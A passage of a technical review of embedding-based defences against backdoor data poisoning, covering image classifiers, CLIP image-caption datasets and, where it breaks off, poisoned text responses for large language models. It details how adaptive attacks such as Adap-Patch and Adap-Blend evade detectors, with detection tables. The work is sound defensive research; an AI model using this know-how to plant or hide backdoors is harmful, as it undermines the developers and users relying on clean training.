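- **Size.** When 15% of a class of handwritten digits was poisoned, the clusters contained 85% and 15% of the examples. Clean classes split more evenly, although the most uneven split was 70% to 30%.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score measures how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the other one. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so the two ranges overlapped.
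- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the removed examples. The score is the number that receive their given label divided by the number that receive the most common other label. It was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

The third test gave the clearest results, but it requires training a new model. It also seems unsuited to clean-label poison. If a poisoned picture of a bird has the label "bird", the new model should predict that label, and the poisoned cluster would pass the test.

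With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the trained model's embeddings correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into clean and poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 59% correctly, so the method needed the embeddings. It made no mistakes on American traffic signs with 15% or 33% of the class poisoned, or on a set of film reviews. It also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, although k-means could have separated the digits instead of the poison.

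The defender then removes the whole suspicious cluster, or gives its examples the label of their original class and continues training. Relabelling repaired a digit classifier in 14 passes through the data, compared with 80 for training from scratch. Removing a cluster doesn't require the defender to guess how many examples are poisoned. But judging by how clean classes split, a false alarm would discard 30% to 50% of a class.

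### The direction of greatest variance

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the two clusters with a score for each example. Their method also trains a model on the suspect data and takes the embeddings of one class at a time. It subtracts the class average from each embedding and finds v, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. The score of example i is

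scoreᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

where hᵢ is its embedding and h̄ is the class average. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

The method works if the poison makes its own direction the one with the greatest variance. Consider the line from the average clean embedding to the average poisoned one. If the averages are a distance Δ apart and the poisoned share of the class is ε, the gap between them adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along that line. With a distance of 10 and a variance of 1 within each group, the figures are:

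| Poisoned share of the class | Variance added by the gap | Total variance along the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 5.75 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.10 |

At 5%, the variance along this line is almost six times the clean variance, so v will probably point along it. At 0.5%, it is only one and a half times the clean variance. Clean embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, because pictures of birds differ in species, pose and background. If any of these differences produced twice the clean variance along this line, v would point in that direction instead. The score might then measure how unusual the background is, and most poisoned images would get ordinary scores. The method would miss them because v pointed in the wrong direction, even though the average poisoned image would still be 10 standard deviations from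 the clean average along the right one.

Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the two groups with few errors if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. In the example, this condition requires a poisoned share of at least 6%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work when the share is smaller.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, with a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. As the theory predicts, adding poisoned car images to the cat class raised the largest singular value of the embeddings, which grows with the square root of the variance, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. Distance from the origin separated poisoned from clean images much less clearly, and the method did not work on raw pixels.

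In most of the main tests, the filter removed all the poisoned images or left fewer than 10. In the worst case, it left 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% error rate of a model trained on clean data. Merging cats and dogs into one class made the clean embeddings more varied, but the filter never left more than six poisoned images.

The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The method removes 1.5 times that number from every class because it doesn't identify the target class. Suppose CIFAR-10 contains 150 poisoned images and the defender guesses this number correctly. The filter removes 225 images from each of the 10 classes, or 2,250 in total, at least 2,100 of which are clean. That is 4.2% of the clean data, the same false positive rate that Qi and colleagues measured for several attacks. For the WaNet attack,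 the filter removed 48% of the clean images.

Clean-label poison can defeat the score completely. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images with no visible trigger, whose embeddings lie among those of clean images in the target class. In each test, 100 of the 800 images in the class were poisoned, and the spectral filter flagged about 135. Choosing 135 images at random would catch about 17 poisoned ones. The filter caught none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half for just one pair, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine.

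### Removing the natural variation first

SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) addresses the problem that clean examples naturally vary a lot in some directions. It reduces the embeddings of a class to their leading directions and estimates how much clean examples vary in each. It then whitens the embeddings, which means rescaling them so that clean examples would have a variance of 1 in every direction.

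In the example with 0.5% poison, suppose that the background direction has a variance of 2, all from clean examples, and the poison direction has a variance of 1.5, of which clean examples account for 1. Dividing each direction's variance by its clean variance gives 1 for the background direction and 1.5 for the poison direction, so the poison direction now has the greater variance.

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimate of the variance, which limits the influence of outliers. An ordinary estimate would include the poison, so whitening would divide 1.5 by 1.5, leaving a variance of 1 in every direction and no sign of the poison. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), which adapts SPECTRE to models trained jointly by many devices, constructs a case in which filtering without whitening, or with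 ordinary whitening, provably does not reduce the poisoned share.

After whitening, SPECTRE scores each example by its distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions that still have unusually high variance. The score can therefore reflect several suspicious directions instead of only one. Like the spectral filter, SPECTRE removes 1.5 times as many examples as are expected to be poisoned.

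Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE detected at least 78% of the poison from each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, usually with a false positive rate of 2%. On the German traffic signs, it detected none of the poison from four of the nine attacks. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which poisoned datasets that had been compressed into a few synthetic images, also found that SPECTRE's performance depended on the dataset. SPECTRE could find the triggers in some of these datasets, including one made from photographs of house numbers, but could not separate clean from poisoned images on CIFAR-10.

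### Comparing one group with two

SCAn (Tang et al., 2021) uses other classes to estimate normal variation within a class. It treats an embedding as the sum of its class average and the example's individual variation, and assumes that this variation follows the same pattern in every class. For instance, birds and lorries have different averages, but a change in lighting should affect their embeddings in similar ways.

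The defender estimates this shared variation from a small set of trusted, labelled images. For each class in the suspect data, SCAn then fits one description with a single average and another with two, and measures how much better the second fits. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so SCAn checks whether the improvement is unusually large compared with other classes. If it is, SCAn removes the examples in the suspicious group. As with activation clustering, the number removed depends on the data rather than a quota.

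Tang and colleagues designed SCAn partly for triggers that work only on certain classes, such as their own TaCT attack. These triggers make the poisoned embeddings harder to distinguish, because the model has to use the image's original content as well as the trigger. In the comparison by Qi and colleagues, SCAn found all the TaCT poison on the traffic signs but none of it on CIFAR-10. Its false positive rate never exceeded 2.6%, far below that of the spectral filter.

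### Poison that does not separate

These four detectors all assume that the model gives clean and poisoned examples in the same class noticeably different embeddings. Training does not guarantee this, because it rewards the model for giving the right label, which the model can do whether the two groups' embeddings are far apart or mixed together.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that examples poisoned with subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10, separate poorly from clean ones. Tran and colleagues had earlier removed nearly all the poisoned examples for some single-pixel triggers, so a trigger's size alone doesn't determine how well they separate. How strongly the model responds to the trigger seems to matter more.

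In a separate 2023 paper, Qi and others showed that an attacker can suppress the separation. Their attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, make the link between trigger and target class less consistent, so the trigger no longer dominates the embedding. Qi and colleagues later included both attacks in their comparison of detectors. The table gives the percentage of poison detected on CIFAR-10, then on the traffic signs. A dash means they did not run the test.

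| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 / 98 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
| Trojan | 18 / 98 | 0 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Blend | 92 / 94 | 66 / 96 | 93 / 96 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| CL | 59 / – | 0 / – | 100 / – | 100 / – | 100 / – |
| SIG | 99 / 61 | >99 / 80 | 98 / 64 | 99 / 39 | 100 / 100 |
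| Dynamic | 68 / 92 | 0 / 87 | 96 / 79 | 100 / 98 | >99 / 99 |
| ISSBA | 95 / – | 93 / – | 92 / – | 93 / – | 100 / – |
| WaNet | 87 / 54 | 95 / 0 | 88 / 93 | 89 / 0 | 97 / >99 |
| TaCT | 25 / 99 | 0 / >99 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 99 |
| Adap-Patch | 1 / 65 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 78 / 0 | 96 / 94 |
| Adap-Blend | 52 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 96 / 98 |

The most informative comparison is between Blend and its disguised version, Adap-Blend, which both spread a faint picture over the whole image. On CIFAR-10, switching from Blend to Adap-Blend cut SCAn's detection rate from 93% to 0% and that of spectral signatures from 92% to 52%, while the attack's success rate fell from 94% to 85%. On the traffic signs, the success rate fell only from 98% to 94%, while the detection rates of SCAn and SPECTRE fell from over 95% to zero.

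Many of the zeros arise because activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE first flag suspicious classes. If they don't flag the target class, they miss all the poison in it, however well they could have separated it from the clean examples. This can also make an average misleading. Activation clustering detected an average of 66% of the Blend poison on CIFAR-10 over three runs, but the standard deviation was 46 percentage points, so it probably found nearly all the poison in two runs and none in the third.

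Removing most of the poison did not always stop the attack. On the traffic signs, activation clustering removed 96% of the Blend poison, but the attack still succeeded 72% of the time. SPECTRE removed only 78% of the Adap-Patch poison on CIFAR-10, but this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 1%.

The separation between poisoned and clean examples also depends on the defender's choices. Qi and colleagues found that Adap-Blend poison was much easier to distinguish in the embeddings of a standard ResNet18, a network with 11.2 million parameters, than in those of a smaller network with 270,000. Randomly altering the training images, a common way to improve accuracy, can also increase the separation. Poison hidden in one model's embeddings may therefore be detectable in another's, so a defender could check several models. But each additional model needs its own training run, and clean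 examples flagged by any one of them would add to the false positives.

### Keeping the backdoor while disrupting everything else

Confusion training, Qi and colleagues' own method, actively separates poisoned from clean examples instead of relying on separation to appear by itself. It uses randomly labelled trusted images to disrupt what a model has learned about clean examples, then flags the examples the model still fits.

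The procedure starts with a model trained normally on the suspect data, so the model has learned any backdoor in it. Each step of further training uses one batch of suspect examples and one batch of trusted images. The trusted images have random labels that are always wrong, and their batch has a much larger weight in the loss. Since the trusted images don't contain the trigger, they include no examples that conflict with the backdoor.

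The random labels change at every step. If they stayed the same, the model could memorise them, along with all the suspect data, and every example would look poisoned. Excluding the correct label also reduces false alarms. Random guessing among 10 classes would match a clean image's label 10% of the time, but a model that has learned to avoid the correct label matches it less often.

Qi and colleagues repeat this process for several rounds. After each round, they discard the suspect examples with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, and use the rest in the next. The poisoned share of the remaining data rises, which strengthens the backdoor relative to everything else. Finally, they identify the likely target class by clustering and flag only the examples in it that the model still fits.

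Confusion training was tested against 14 attacks on four datasets, including ImageNet and a collection of malware. Its false positive rate in the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign comparison was at most 3.5%, and models trained on the filtered data had attack success rates below 5%. Precision is still modest when poison is rare. For the Blend attack on CIFAR-10, confusion training found all 150 poisoned images but also flagged about 800 clean ones, a false positive rate of 1.6%, so about 16% of the flagged images were poisoned.

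On CIFAR-10, it also detected nearly all the poison from most attacks at poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. At 0.1%, its detection rates for the two adaptive attacks fell slightly but remained higher than those of SCAn and SPECTRE.

The method's need for trusted images is a limitation, although the images don't need labels because the ordinary model can supply good enough ones. The main tests used 2,000 trusted images. With only 250, the method flagged up to 21% of clean CIFAR-10 images and detected 84% of the Adap-Patch poison. Models trained on the filtered data still had an accuracy above 91% and an attack success rate of at most about 5%. Losing a fifth of the clean examples may be acceptable for a large dataset, but it could be a serious problem for a small one with rare classes.

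Confusion training also depends on the choice of network. It was reliable with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which the researchers consider harder to train. A defender who chose an unsuitable network might not notice the failure without known poisoned examples to test the filter on.

All these results come from the method's developers, and defences often perform differently in other set-ups. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. Few considered clean-label poison, and hardly any considered attackers who knew about the defence. When Abad and colleagues reran a selection of defences in more than 3,000 experiments, the defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset,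 network and attack. The original tests of confusion training were broader than most and included ImageNet, clean-label poison and adaptive attacks. Its results are therefore more credible than those of a defence tested only on simple patches, but they still need independent testing.

Confusion training also assumes that the poisoned examples share a pattern the model can still learn after it has lost the normal meaning of the labels. Poisoned examples aimed at a single test image, with no common trigger, may not share one. Clean examples, on the other hand, could. If every picture of a horse in the suspect dataset had the same photographer's watermark, and the trusted images had no watermarks, the model could continue to recognise horses by the watermark. The filter would then flag these harmless pictures as poisoned.

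## Distances to nearest neighbours in image-text datasets

The detectors in the previous section compare examples that have the same label. Captioned images from the web have no labels, so a defender has to compare each image with the images nearest to it. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoned images were unusually far from their neighbours, and that simple distance scores separated them from clean images almost perfectly in most tests. In a later retest, the method detected hardly any of the poisoned images.

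### Images and captions in one space

Their work concerns CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), a method that trains two networks together. One network turns images into embeddings, and the other turns captions into embeddings of the same length. Training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch. For image xᵢ with caption tᵢ, the loss is

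lossᵢ = −ln [ exp(s(xᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity of two embeddings, the sum covers every caption in the batch, and τ is a number that the model learns and that controls how much small differences in similarity count. CLIP also calculates the same loss for each caption against all the images, then averages the two.

Suppose a batch has three captions and τ is 0.1. An image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to each of the others. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, so the fraction is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. Training lowers the loss by raising the first similarity or reducing the other two.

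The model can classify pictures even though it was not trained on class labels. It compares a picture with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest. If the model has a backdoor that targets bananas, it places any picture with the trigger near the banana caption.

This kind of training has no classes for a defender to cluster. Most captions are unique, and many mention several things. A defender could group the images whose captions mention a particular object, but would have to guess which object the attacker had chosen. The poison also stays at its overall share of the dataset, which can be as low as 0.01%, because there is no target class for it to be concentrated in.

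### Three measures of isolation

The simplest score is k-dist(q), the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour. With k set to 16, an image gets a high score unless at least 16 others lie close to it.

Harmless pictures of rare subjects also have few close neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by comparing an image's distance with the distances of its neighbours:

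SLOF(q) = (1/k) × Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

where the sum covers the k nearest neighbours o. A value near 1 means that the image is about as isolated as its neighbours are.

Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) refines SLOF by taking into account how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. This growth rate is the local intrinsic dimensionality, m. If doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours, m is 1, and if it quadruples the number, m is 2. DAO raises each ratio to this power:

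DAO(q) = (1/k) × Σ (k-dist(q) / k-dist(o))^m(o)

where m(o) is the dimensionality around neighbour o. When m is 1 everywhere, DAO equals SLOF. The power converts a ratio of distances into a ratio of densities. In two dimensions, for example, a circle with three times the radius has nine times the area, so the same number of neighbours are spread nine times as thinly.

The following example uses k = 3 and a dimensionality of 2:

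| Image | k-dist | k-dist of its three neighbours | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmless, rare subject | 6 | 5, 6, 6 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Poisoned | 6 | 2, 2, 3 | 2.67 | 7.33 |

The harmless and the poisoned image have the same k-dist, but only the poisoned one is much more isolated than its neighbours. DAO widens the gap, but the defender has to estimate m from a few distances, and an error in m matters more when m is large. A ratio of 1.2 gives 6.2 if m is 10 and 38 if m is 20.

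### Results with two image encoders

Huang and colleagues tested these scores on the 2.3 million captioned images they could still download from CC3M, a web dataset of about 3 million. For each attack, they trained a CLIP model on the poisoned data for 30 passes. They compared each image with a random batch of 2,048 images and their captions, using k = 16. They repeated the tests with two image encoders, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

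They looked for the lowest poison rate at which each attack still worked reasonably well. With ResNet-50, 0.01% was enough for a patch trigger and for an attack on a single picture, which is about 230 images. The clean-label attack used 0.07%, and all the others used 0.1%, as did the patch trigger with ViT-B/16. The table gives AUROCs, with attack success rates in brackets:

| Attack | ResNet-50, SLOF | ViT-B/16, k-dist | ViT-B/16, SLOF |
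|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.999 (100%) | 0.985 (99.8%) | 0.964 |
| Clean-label, with a patch | 0.971 (95%) | 0.692 (19%) | 0.715 |
| Nashville: colour filter | 0.996 (79%) | 0.991 (41%) | 0.977 |
| WaNet: slight warping | 0.999 (84%) | 0.985 (12%) | 0.966 |
| Blend: faint picture over the whole image | 0.999 (76%) | 0.997 (96%) | 0.884 |
| SIG: faint stripes | 0.997 (67%) | 0.993 (83%) | 0.973 |
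| BLTO: optimised trigger | 0.999 (98%) | 0.912 (13%) | 0.944 |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.997 (80%) | 0.955 (29%) | 0.966 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.987 (75%) | 0.783 (36%) | 0.862 |
| Single picture, no trigger | >0.999 (100%) | 0.957 (100%) | 0.985 |

With ResNet-50, all three scores gave nearly the same results. SLOF caught 95% of the patch poison at a false positive rate of only 0.25%. Precision would still be about 4%, because 0.25% of 2.3 million is 5,750 clean images, flagged alongside about 220 poisoned ones. Precision would be about 76% for Blend, which had ten times as much poison and a false positive rate of 0.03%.

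Clean-label poison was the hardest to detect. The attack put the patch only on pictures whose captions already mentioned the target. These captions vary as much as ordinary ones, so the model may learn a less distinctive response to the patch. With ResNet-50, catching 95% of this poison meant flagging 11% of the clean images. With ViT-B/16, it meant flagging about 80%, too many for the filter to be useful.

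The clean-label attack succeeded only 19% of the time with ViT-B/16, so the model had hardly learned the backdoor the score was meant to detect. But a weak attack was not always hard to detect, since k-dist had an AUROC of 0.985 on WaNet, which succeeded only 12% of the time.

With ViT-B/16, SLOF and DAO often did worse than k-dist, the simplest score. When set to catch 95% of the Blend poison, k-dist flagged 0.07% of the clean images, SLOF 63% and DAO 72%. SLOF and DAO did better when several triggers had several targets, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.87 against 0.78 for k-dist. Averaged over the ten attacks, all three had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.93. A defender doesn't know the attack in advance, so these results give little reason to prefer DAO, despite its stronger theoretical basis.

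The encoder matters more than the formula. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with ResNet-50 and then training whichever model the developer wants.

The ResNet-50 results held up fairly well on two other web datasets. On CC12M, which is about four times as large as CC3M, SLOF had an AUROC above 0.99 for every attack except clean-label poison, where it was 0.90. On RedCaps, a collection of captioned pictures from Reddit, its AUROC was 0.94 for the patch attack and 0.89 for clean-label poison.

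The isolation forest, a general-purpose outlier detector, also reached an AUROC of at least 0.94 on every attack on CC3M with ResNet-50. This suggests that the poisoned examples had unusual embeddings however one measured it. The low-loss rule from Anti-Backdoor Learning reached AUROCs of only 0.28 to 0.64. Huang and colleagues point out that CLIP's loss on an image depends on the other pairs in the batch, which adds noise to any score based on loss.

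### Removing the most isolated images

To test the scores as a defence, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores under ResNet-50 and trained a new model on the rest. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for both the patch trigger and the single picture, and from 95% to 0% for clean-label poison. In four other tests it fell below 1%. It remained higher for the colour filter, falling from 79% to 9.6%, and for the attack with several triggers and several targets, falling from 75% to 15%.

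The filter must have caught more than 95% of the poison even in those two cases, because 95% recall needed false positive rates of only 0.3% and 4.3%. Up to about 115 poisoned images could still have remained. The clean-label attack stopped working even though the filter left at least 80 of its images, so the number of remaining images doesn't fully explain the difference. With an added training objective that compares images with one another, both residual success rates dropped to 0.3% or less.

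Removing 10% of the dataset changed ImageNet accuracy by at most one percentage point, but accuracy was only about 17% to begin with because CC3M is small for this type of training. In a second test, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' embeddings. Average accuracy over seven datasets fell by 3.1 points for the attack with three triggers and one target, and by 1.1 points or less for the others. They argue that the filter removes many worthless images along with the poison. They don't compare it with removing a random 10%, so it is unclear how much the choice of images contributed to the result. Removing less could also have worked, since 1% was enough to stop the patch attack and 5–10% was enough for most of the others.

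Scoring CC3M took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, or about one GPU-hour. Training the CLIP model that produces the embeddings took about 100 GPU-hours, and training its replacement took about another 100. Scoring therefore adds little compute, but the defence as a whole roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

### Why poison looks isolated in a small batch

Poisoned images look isolated because each batch contains very few of them, even though images with the same trigger should have similar embeddings. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image in a batch of 2,048 has an 81% chance of being the only one. Its 16th-nearest neighbour will almost certainly be clean, and therefore far away. A clean image usually has many similar images in the same batch.

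The attack on a single picture adds that picture about 230 times with different captions. If the defender compared each image with the whole dataset, every copy would have more than 200 practically identical neighbours and would look less isolated than almost any clean image. Using a batch of 2,048 therefore helps the detector work, as well as cutting the number of comparisons by a factor of about 1,100.

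As the poison rate rises, a batch contains more poisoned images, and the explanation predicts that detection should fail once they outnumber k. Huang and colleagues tested this with the patch trigger and ResNet-50:

| Poison rate | k | Other poisoned images expected in the batch | AUROC, k-dist | AUROC, SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 16 | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
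| 1% | 16 | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 16 | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 16 | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 |
| 10% | 256 | 205 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Detection got worse at a 10% poison rate, and raising k above the expected number of poisoned images restored it. However, the scores were still excellent at 5%, when the 16th neighbour would normally be another poisoned image. The poisoned images must therefore have been farther from one another than clean images were from their own neighbours. At low poison rates, they are isolated partly because they are rare and partly because they are spread out.

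Local intrinsic dimensionality can also be used alone as a score, but its ranking reversed as the poison rate rose. Its AUROC was 0.99 at a poison rate of 0.01% and 0.003 at 1%, so a defender who didn't know the poison rate couldn't tell which end of the ranking to remove.

The batch also has to be representative. According to the instructions for the researchers' code, indexed in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, a random batch should reflect the full dataset's poison rate; otherwise, the defender may need a clean reference set. For example, if a defender scored only images from one suspicious website, poisoned examples could make up much of the batch and look normal.

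Comparing an image with altered copies of itself avoids this dependence on other images. *BackdoorIDS*, by a different team (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), hides more and more of a picture and tracks how its embedding moves. A clean picture's embedding drifts gradually, while the embedding of a picture with a trigger hardly moves at first and then jumps once enough of the trigger is hidden. The team designed the method to check new inputs to a trained encoder. By default it encodes 192 versions of each picture, so applying it to all of CC3M would take about twice as much computation as training the image encoder for 30 passes over the data.

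### An accidental backdoor

Huang and colleagues also scored CC3M without adding any poison and looked through the images with the highest DAO scores. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which websites had substituted for deleted pictures. The dataset still had the original captions, which no longer matched the images.

Others were 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. They made up about 0.03% of the dataset, so a random batch of 2,048 would contain fewer than one on average. This explains how such a repetitive group could look isolated.

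The researchers suspected that the cakes worked as a backdoor that nobody had planted. To check, they searched for a pattern that would make the model match any picture to the cake caption. They added that caption as an extra class and attached the pattern to ImageNet pictures, according to their project page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*. Their own model matched 92% of these pictures to the cake caption. A public model trained on CC12M, from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, matched 99%.

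For comparison, two runs of the same search for "a photo of great white shark" produced patterns that succeeded 45% and 13% of the time. But the comparison is biased towards the cake search, which began with a real cake picture, while the shark searches began with random noise. Adding part of a cake to a picture also makes it match a cake caption somewhat, even without a backdoor. An accidental backdoor is plausible, but the success rates probably overstate the evidence for it.

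The cakes and placeholders also show why a high score is poor evidence of an attack. Any distinctive group of images rare enough to appear about once per batch could score highly. Removing duplicated cakes or dead links does little harm, but the same filter could remove legitimate pictures of a rare subject.

### A retest that found almost no poison

*TraceGuard* reports much less favourable results for a detector labelled Detect-CLIP. Over 19 attacks, Detect-CLIP caught an average of 7.4% of the poison and flagged 3.8% of the clean examples. Much of the small gap between those rates came from one attack, Shadowcast, where it caught half of the poison. For the other 18, the averages were 5.0% and 3.7%, so it did little better than removing examples at random.

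The detector that *TraceGuard* calls Detect-CLIP is Huang and colleagues' method. The appendix gives its full name as Detect-CLIP-Backdoor-Samples, which is the name of Huang and colleagues' published code, and cites their paper. The *TraceGuard* team used official code and recommended settings where these existed, but they don't state which of the scores they used for Detect-CLIP, or which encoder, value of k or cutoff.

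The threshold can't explain most of the gap. A looser one might have helped on the three datasets where Detect-CLIP flagged nothing. But in ten of the 19 tests, Detect-CLIP flagged between 4.6% and 5% of the clean examples, which should have been more than enough for an effective score to catch the poison. With a patch trigger, it caught 4.8% of the poison and flagged 4.95% of the clean images, about the same as guessing. In the original ResNet-50 tests, flagging 0.25% of the clean images was enough to catch 95% of the patch poison.

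Differences between the attacks explain some of it. Nine of the 19 target the fine-tuning of models that write text about pictures, which Huang and colleagues did not design their method for. Several others use poison made to resemble clean data, which Huang and colleagues' adaptive test did not cover. The attacker in that test also controlled the training, which an attacker who can only add data does not, and used this control to penalise high SLOF scores. The AUROC rose slightly to 1.000.

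Newer attacks can't fully explain the poor results in the retest, because it also included two attacks from the 2022 work by Carlini and Terzis that Huang and colleagues followed. Detect-CLIP caught 4.8% of the poison from the patch backdoor and none from the attack on a single picture. The poison rate is also an unlikely cause. In *TraceGuard*'s test of several attacks combined, 0.6% of the data was poisoned. If the separate tests used similar rates, they were well within the range where the original scores worked.

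The encoder is the most likely reason that recall was close to the false positive rate. The instructions indexed by Ecosyste.ms specify a CLIP model trained on the images that the defender wants to check, because a model has to learn the backdoor before the trigger can strongly affect its embeddings. *TraceGuard* is meant for defenders who filter data before training and use ready-made encoders. If the team also ran Detect-CLIP with a ready-made encoder, a small trigger patch would barely have changed an image's embedding, and Detect-CLIP would have flagged poisoned images about as often as clean ones.

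*TraceGuard* supports this explanation with another measurement, which used a ready-made CLIP encoder to find how densely other images surround clean and poisoned ones in five attacks. In four of them, the median density of the poisoned images differed from the clean median by at most 0.13 times the interquartile range of the clean values (the spread of their middle half), so a score based on isolation would have almost nothing to detect. The density differed clearly in the fifth attack, MP-Nav, which *TraceGuard* attributes to the attack concentrating its poison in one visual neighbourhood. Such images would tend to look crowded rather than isolated.

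If the team did train a CLIP model on each poisoned dataset, the amount of training data could be the cause instead. Their patch test used 100,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M, compared with 2.3 million in the original, and a model trained on so little data may learn the trigger less reliably. The results after filtering don't show which explanation is right. The patch attack's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points after Detect-CLIP had removed 4.8% of the poison, but by only 37.5 points after TraceGuard had removed all of it. Most of the changes reported for this attack are multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests that the team measured success on very few images, perhaps eight.

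To test whether the encoder was responsible, researchers could score the same patch-poisoned dataset with both a ready-made encoder and a model trained on that dataset. For now, the near-perfect results apply only to defenders who first train a CLIP model on the suspect data, preferably with ResNet-50.

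## Embedding checks on text and code datasets

An attacker can alter a text example's prompt, its response or both, so the defender has to choose which part to examine, as with perplexity, and also how to embed it. A detector has caught more than 95% of the poison with almost no false alarms when these choices suited the attack. Other detectors have done little better than guessing, in at least one case probably because they examined the part that the attacker had not altered.

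### Prompt, response or pair

Embedding the prompts can reveal a trigger that many of them share, such as a rare word or an odd sentence structure, but not a wrong answer. Embedding the responses can reveal malicious text that recurs in many of them, but it misses a response that would be correct for a different prompt. To detect such a mismatch, such as a hostile film review labelled "positive", the defender has to consider the prompt and response together.

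The simplest embedding is a list of word counts, which depends on exact wording. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 0 when the texts share no words and 1 when the counts are identical. Suppose two ten-word translations share no words, and an attacker adds the same five-word sentence to both. If no word repeats within either text, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.33. If the attacker worded the sentence differently in each translation, the similarity could stay at 0.

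A sentence encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so it can match paraphrases. But it groups texts largely by subject, and a short addition to two unrelated texts may barely change their embeddings. Embeddings from the model being trained can reflect the backdoor itself, but the defender must choose where in the model to take them from. In a model that reads from left to right, the activations at the last token can reflect both prompt and response. In an encoder–decoder model, the encoder reads only the prompt, so its activations contain no direct information about the response.

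### Searching outwards from a known error

In an early test on text, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for poisoned examples whose embeddings were close to that of a sentence the classifier was known to mislabel. For *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, they added 50 poisoned examples to a set of film-review sentences, and the resulting classifier often labelled negative sentences as positive if they mentioned a chosen phrase, such as a film title. The poisoned examples did not contain the phrase, so a defender could not find them by searching for it.

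The researchers assumed that the defender had noticed the model's mistakes and knew which phrase caused them. They ranked the training examples by how far each one's embedding was from that of the nearest misclassified sentence. Using this ranking, the defender would have found 42 of the 50 poisoned examples after checking 1,555 of the 6,970 training examples, compared with about 11 if they had checked the same number in random order. With a ranking by perplexity, the defender would have found 18 after checking 622.

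In the embeddings of a model trained on clean data, many of the poisoned examples were not close to the misclassified sentences. Some became close only in the poisoned model's embeddings, so a ready-made encoder would probably have missed them. Even with the poisoned model, finding the last few could require reading up to half the dataset. The method is better suited to investigating a known fault than to screening data, because it can only start once someone has noticed the fault.

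### Poisoned responses with the same wording

A filter can do without a known mistake if the poisoned responses resemble one another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, built a detector, RFTC, for attacks that add a fixed malicious sentence to otherwise normal responses. Unlike the isolated images in the CLIP experiments, this poison is unusually close together. RFTC works in four steps:

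1. A small reference model answers each prompt. RFTC splits the response in the dataset into sentences and calculates what share of each sentence's two-word sequences also occurs in the reference answer. If the share is below 10% for any sentence, the example is suspicious.
2. RFTC turns each suspicious response into a list of weighted word counts, known as TF-IDF.
3. K-means sorts these lists into up to ten clusters. RFTC stops adding clusters when another one would no longer make them much tighter.
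4. RFTC treats the cluster with the largest average distance from its centre as clean and removes all the others.

In its basic form, the weight of a word in a response is

weight = count × ln(N / n)

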